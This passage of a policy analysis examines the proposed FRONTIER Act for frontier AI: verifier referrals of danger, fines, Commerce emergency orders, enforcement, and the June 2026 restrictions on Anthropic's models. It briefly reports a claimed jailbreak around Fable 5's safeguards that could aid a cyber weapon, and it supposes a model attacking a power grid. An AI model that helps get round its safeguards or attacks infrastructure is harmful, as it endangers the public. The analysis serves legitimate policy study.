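In 2003, the GAO counted only about 30 reports from auditors to the SEC since the duty began. An earlier GAO study had found 919 announcements between January 1997 and June 2002 in which companies said they were correcting their accounts because of irregularities. Many of those irregularities were honest mistakes or didn't break the law, so they needed no report. Some companies will also have dealt with illegal acts after the auditor's first warning, as Congress wanted. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that auditors sometimes avoided reaching the conclusion that would have required a report.

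Unlike an auditor under section 10A, a verifier can go to the Secretary without first giving managers time to act, which is the right choice for an imminent danger. But the bill shares section 10A's main weakness, because a private firm that depends on its client decides when the duty begins.

### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a suspicious-activity report when they suspect a crime such as money laundering, generally in transactions of $5,000 or more. They normally have 30 days from first detecting the suspicious facts, and they may not tell the customer about the report. Penalties for failing to report can be severe. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering.

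Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. The group wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the figure understates how many are useful. It still suggests that much of the effort spent on reporting produces little.

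The economist Előd Takáts explained how penalties can cause over-reporting in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank knows more than the government about which transactions are suspicious, and the government uses the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. Larger fines for failing to report at first make the bank watch more carefully, but beyond some point they make it report transactions that it thinks are probably innocent. A bank that reports everything helps investigators choose no more than one that reports nothing. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

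| | Section 10A | Bank reports | FRONTIER Act referrals of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | Managers and the audit committee | The government | The Secretary |
| What triggers the duty | A likely illegal act with material effects that the company hasn't remedied | Suspicion | The verifier's determination of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Final deadline | One business day for the company, then one for the auditor | Usually 30 days after detecting the facts | 72 hours after the determination |
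| Number of reports | About 30 by 2003 | About 4.6 million in fiscal 2023 | None yet |

Charging verifiers a fee for referrals would be a mistake if their clients can dismiss them, because they already risk losing income when they refer a danger. A verifier with two clients risks half its income, whereas a large bank loses little by reporting one customer among millions. Such verifiers would probably behave more like auditors, while those with assigned clients might behave more like banks.

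### Choosing the duty and the threshold

A good reason to keep referrals of imminent danger compulsory is that a verifier can make them more easily than optional ones. A developer can treat an optional referral as a hostile act and replace the verifier with a firm that would have stayed silent. When every verifier must refer the same facts, the developer gains less by switching, and the verifier can truthfully explain that it had no choice.

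There is a case for requiring verifiers to refer a developer that denies access to important records or lies to the government. Either violation prevents the verifier from judging the danger at all, and the verifier can document both. Verifiers should be free to decide whether to refer minor violations, such as a response that arrives two days late, because compulsory referrals would waste prosecutors' time.

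The probability that justifies a referral is lower when the possible harm is larger. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, r the share of that chance that early action would remove, L the loss and c the cost of investigating. A referral is worthwhile if p × r × L > c. If an investigation costs $2 million and early action halves the chance of a catastrophe, a cyberattack that would cause $1 billion in losses is worth referring if its probability is above 1 in 250. For a pandemic that would cause $10 trillion in losses, the threshold is 1 in 2.5 million.

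Nobody can measure a chance that small, and a rule based on it would require a referral for almost any weakness involving dangerous biology. The formula also treats each investigation as separate, but every weak referral makes officials slower to recognise a serious one. With about five very large developers, there would be far fewer referrals than in banking. Two a month about each developer would still come to 120 a year, or one every three days, and the Secretary would soon stop treating them as emergencies.

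The law should therefore use two thresholds. A verifier would send an early warning to the Under Secretary's technical staff when a weakness could become an imminent risk before the next report. It would refer the weakness to the Secretary only when it reasonably believed that waiting was dangerous. Early warnings would partly meet Fathom's request for earlier government pressure on companies, though warnings alone wouldn't make a company fix anything.

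Neither threshold would help detect when a verifier fails to make a referral it should have made. US bank examiners encourage banks to record why they decided against filing a report. Verifiers should have to keep a similar log of every danger that an assessor thought might be imminent, with the date, the decision and the reasons. The Under Secretary could then inspect a sample of entries and ask a second verifier whether it would have made the same decisions.

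## What prosecutors and the Commerce Secretary can do with a referral

Attorneys general also prosecute crimes, but under the FRONTIER Act they would mostly bring civil suits, asking a court to fine a company or to issue an injunction ordering it to do something or stop doing it. The bill creates only one crime. Anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years and pay up to $1 million per violation. Prosecutors could still use general fraud laws against a developer that deceived officials, as they did against Boeing.

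### The duties that carry fines

Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill lets a court fine a very large developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as another one. To avoid these fines, the developer must:

- retain a licensed verifier
- give the verifier timely access to records, staff and systems
- respond on time to each regular and supplemental report
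- obtain an extra assessment when the Under Secretary orders one
- publish the verifier's regular report with no more redactions than the bill allows
- make no material misrepresentation or omission in its post-assessment report

The bill lists these duties by subsection, and the list seems to contain a mistake. It includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general opt in and places no duty on developers. It omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, and subsection (n), which requires them to show unredacted reports to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General on request. A court could still order a developer to obey either omitted subsection, but an injunction can't restore records already destroyed, and section 5 sets no fine for destroying them.

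Section 4 sets fines at the same rate for any violation of that section, such as breaking a published framework or reporting a critical safety incident late.

### A critical report with no penalty behind it

Neither list includes a duty to make safeguards adequate. If a verifier reported that a developer's filter against requests for weapons advice was too weak, and the developer refused to change it, an attorney general who wanted to sue would have few arguments.

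The developer must describe the actions it has taken or intends to take "to implement the corrective actions", which might imply that it has to take some. But the bill lets a verifier keep its licence if a developer ignores good advice, so the drafters evidently expected some developers to refuse, and they set no fine for refusing.

The attorney general would have a better case if the developer had promised something. A framework that commits the developer to repairing weak filters within 30 days is binding under section 4. A developer that told the Under Secretary it would replace the filter, while planning not to, would have made a misrepresentation. A developer that promises little and admits it will do nothing avoids both problems.

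The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap with a regulation requiring every framework to include a promise to carry out the verifier's corrections by a set date. Ignoring a correction would then cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, treats the minimum requirements as binding on frameworks. But section 4 doesn't mention those requirements, and a developer could argue that Congress chose to leave the corrections optional.

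Until a danger becomes imminent, the government can order another assessment and publicity may embarrass the company, but no federal official clearly has the power to make the company fix the filter. Fathom asks for tools to act "upstream" because of this gap, but doesn't name a particular one. The most useful would be a corrective order, in which the Under Secretary adopts a verifier's recommendation after hearing the developer's objections and sets a deadline, with daily fines if the developer misses it.

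Corrective orders would give a developer more reason to replace a strict verifier, because a harsh report would have worse consequences. Congress should therefore combine the power to issue such orders with assigned verifiers. A state could also arguably create the missing duty, because a law that simply required adequate safeguards doesn't clearly fall within any of the three fields in which section 9 bars new state obligations.

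### From a referral to a final order

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order requires a full written finding with facts and reasons. The deadlines run from the day the Secretary serves the provisional order on the developer, not from the referral. In this example, the Secretary takes three days to act, the developer applies for a hearing as late as it can, and the Secretary uses all the time allowed.

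| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier refers the danger |
| 3 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 13 | The developer applies for a hearing, on the last possible day |
| 43 | The Secretary decides the application, on the last possible day |
| 47 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 48 | The provisional order would have lapsed |
| 137 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
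| 227 | A first renewal ends |

The Secretary can't issue a final order before deciding the developer's application, which leaves about five days in this example. The provisional order lapses on day 48, or seven days after the decision if that is sooner. If the developer applies *a* days after service and the Secretary takes *h* days to decide, the Secretary then has the smaller of 7 days and 45 − *a* − *h* days to issue a final order. If the developer never asks for a hearing, the Secretary has about five weeks.

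The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and can't issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. If the Secretary signs the final order even a day late, the developer could switch a dangerous model back on. The Secretary can draft the final order during the hearing, but that makes it tempting to decide the outcome before the developer has finished arguing. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping the provisional order in force until 14 days after the decision.

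Each renewal of an order lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift an order at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the danger is no longer imminent.

An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. It binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the developer, which would probably include a cloud company selling access to the model. It probably wouldn't bind strangers who had already downloaded published weights.

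### Notice, proof and review

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The bill sets no minimum time for these steps, so an hour might be enough. If the danger is too urgent even for that, the Secretary can act first but must explain why in writing and promptly offer a chance to fix the problem.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". A low standard makes sense for a 45-day order to prevent a possible catastrophe, but it makes less sense for a final order that the Secretary can keep renewing. The Secretary's office also acts as both accuser and judge, because the Secretary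 either decides the outcome or picks the officer who conducts the hearing.

The developer is entitled to see all the information the Secretary relied on. This lets the developer find mistakes in the verifier's tests, but might also reveal which of its employees warned the verifier. Congress should allow the Secretary to withhold those employees' names.

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except to hear claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It's unclear whether that exception covers a company's claim that the Secretary is punishing it for its political views. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, perhaps no court would ever decide whether it was lawful. The company could still lose a lot of money in that time. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June newsletter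 post by Dean Ball, points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, judges usually ask whether the official considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether they themselves would have made the same decision.

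Anthropic's rival draft would instead require the department to persuade a judge before halting a model. That protects companies better, but a judge without technical staff might take days to understand the danger. A compromise would let the Secretary's order take effect immediately and let the developer ask a judge, within a week, whether any credible evidence supports it.

### No duty to act

The Secretary "may" issue an emergency order but never has to. The bill gives the verifier 72 hours to refer a danger but sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days, but the Secretary needn't tell Congress about a referral that led to no order. Suing to force an order would rarely help, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce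 the law.

A Secretary may have a good reason to wait, such as a developer having already switched off the model, but may also misjudge the risk, as the FAA did when it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing repaired the software. Congress should require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within 72 hours, with reasons, and to send a copy to the committees that already receive the orders. The Secretary could still decline to act, but the answer would be a record that the Secretary knew about the problem.

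The bill could also discourage the Secretary from publishing methods for judging these dangers. A final order must include a technical assessment that applies those methods, but only if the Secretary has published them. Congress should require the Secretary to publish them.

### Fines against revenue

In a securities filing, Anthropic reported $17 billion of revenue for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day.

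| Maximum fine for one continuing violation | Share of Anthropic's daily revenue | Total after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day (sections 4 and 5) | 0.5% | $45 million |
| $10 million a day (emergency order) | 5.4% | $450 million |

Over the same 45 days, Anthropic would earn about $8.3 billion.

The smaller fine is high enough to enforce duties that are cheap to obey. If a verifier costs $20 million a year, going without one for a year could cost $365 million in fines. But the fine is much too low when obeying means giving up sales. Suppose a framework forbids a company from releasing a model until it repairs a filter, which takes 30 days. If the model would bring in $20 million a day, releasing it early would earn $600 million and cost at most $30 million in fines, if the court counted one violation a day. Even after subtracting the cost of serving the model, the fine would be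 a small part of the gain.

The fine for defying an emergency order has the same weakness, since the model in this example earns twice as much each day as the maximum fine. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent because it applies to the people who would have to keep the model running. The Attorney General can also ask for an injunction against anyone who has broken an emergency order or is about to, and the court must grant it without requiring the usual proof that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

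Flat fines are also much heavier for smaller companies. A developer with $900 million of revenue over three years earns about $800,000 a day, less than the maximum daily fine for breaking its framework. A maximum fine based on revenue would suit both companies better. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue pace.

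### Three enforcers compared

| | Justice Department | State attorneys general | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often years for a fine; an injunction can be much faster | The same | An order takes effect when the Secretary serves it |
| Technical skill | Mostly lawyers, who can hire experts | Varies, with smaller budgets | The Under Secretary's staff, if Congress funds them |
| Evidence | Full reports and supporting materials on request | Verifiers' reports, if they opt in, but no clear right to the supporting materials | Full reports, incident reports and referrals of danger |
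| Political independence | The president can dismiss the Attorney General | Most are elected, and none answers to the president | The president can dismiss the Secretary |

Commerce should be the best at judging a technical emergency, but it was poorly prepared in June. Ball wrote that senior officials had dismissed the new head of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of hiring him, and that the centre's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball had a stake in the matter because he works for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 the government was also restricting. The GAAIA draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, compared with its current $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The bill that replaced the draft authorises no money for the Under Secretary's office.

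State attorneys general know less about AI, but the president can't stop them from suing. Trahan's office compared the draft's shared enforcement to federal laws on children's online privacy and clean air, and argued that having several enforcers keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The bill keeps shared enforcement for the fines in sections 4 and 5, but not for emergency orders, which only the Secretary can issue and only the US Attorney General can sue to enforce. If the US Attorney General refused to sue, a developer could ignore an order without paying anything.

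Elected officials have political motives too. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Some of the new officials may want to sue a well-known company for the publicity. Federal and state lawyers are already opponents. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The task force doesn't prevent states from enforcing a federal law, but a department that is suing a state over its AI rules may be reluctant to share evidence with that state.

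### When federal and state suits overlap

A state attorney general must normally send the US Attorney General a notice and a copy of the complaint before suing. The US Attorney General can then join the case, argue any point in it and appeal.

The Attorney General can also take over enforcement from the states. If the federal government sues first, no state can sue the same developer over the same violations while that case is pending. If a state sues first and the federal government follows, the state's case stops where the two overlap. That part resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding resolution on the merits.

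Suppose California sues a developer that has denied its verifier access for 60 days. The fine could be $60 million. A month later, the U.S. Attorney General sues over the same conduct and settles for $1 million. If the court enters the settlement as a binding judgment, California's case probably never resumes. A state that hadn't yet sued might be better off, because the bill bars it from suing only while the federal case is pending. The developer would argue, though, that the settlement had resolved the matter for everyone.

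Federal priority spares a developer from defending the same claim in several courts. It also lets a friendly Attorney General protect a company by suing it and settling for a small fine. Congress could prevent this by letting states object to a settlement and requiring the judge to decide whether the fine is large enough. Congress should also add a rule for cases where two states sue over the same violation, because the bill has none.

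### The restrictions of June 2026

The Commerce Department has already restricted AI models without a statute designed for the purpose. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week, and Mythos 5 was a more powerful version available only to selected users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

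Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the conflicting accounts the two sides then gave. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

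Outsiders couldn't tell who was right because, as Just Security notes, the government published neither the order nor its reasons. A licensed verifier could have tested the main point in dispute, which was whether the jailbreak gave attackers more help than they could get from other models.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately notify a company that certain exports need a licence. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the framework plausible but questioned whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law didn't clearly cover it. Rozenshtein suggested that a dangerous answer from the model might itself count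 as controlled technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objected that the letter restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular answers.

Commerce later let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) also describes a review of national security concerns. But Ball had written during the crisis that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

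| | June 2026 | Section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | No specific ones in the letter | In writing with every order |
| Chance to fix the problem first | Disputed | Required, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Conditions for lifting the restriction | None published | Stated in the order |
| Hearing | None required | Decision within 30 days of the developer's application |

Section 8 wouldn't necessarily have brought the models back sooner, because the restrictions lasted 18 days and a provisional order can last 45 days without court review. Export-control law also exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic would have gained little in court. But it would have received written reasons to answer and conditions to meet. The Secretary might also have chosen a narrower restriction, such as blocking the one technique.

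The Secretary might not have been able to issue an order. Anthropic described the flaws as far too minor to cause $1 billion of damage. The cyber weapon Sacks described might have caused that much, but the bill counts only help that "is not publicly available", and Anthropic maintained that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered the same help. The bill doesn't make clear whether help from a rival's model counts as public. Its exclusion for public information covers only information that people can get from a source other than a foundation model, which suggests that such help shouldn't count. Congress should settle the question, because otherwise the developers of two dangerous models could each avoid an order by pointing to the other's model.

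### The exclusive route

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction that bypassed it would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the court in Washington to block it immediately.

The clause applies only when officials act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the June letter gave no such reason. Commerce could send the same letter again, cite only the export rules and argue that section 8 doesn't apply. Anthropic would then have to prove the real reason, perhaps from public statements like Sacks's. Officials could also describe a danger as serious but not catastrophic, which would leave the company with less protection than if the danger were greater.

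The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants limits on every executive power that one official could use to suppress a model. Congress could partly do this by requiring written reasons and a hearing whenever a federal agency suspends a frontier model on any safety or security ground. Intelligence agencies would object that written reasons can expose their sources, but section 8 already lets the Secretary redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex.

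An exclusive route could also delay the response to an emergency. The FBI would apparently need an order from the Commerce Secretary before it could cut off a developer's data centre, even if a model inside it were attacking a power grid. Congress should let other agencies act for a day or two to stop an attack in progress while they wait for the order.

The clause binds only federal officials, and section 9 doesn't mention emergency shutdowns, so California could probably still adopt the shutdown power its experts recommended. A rival federal bill would conflict with the clause directly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu, a California Democrat, wants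 Congress to pass it before January. If both bills became law as written, the department could lose that power whenever the danger was catastrophic and imminent, because the FRONTIER Act overrides any law that doesn't expressly refer to section 8.
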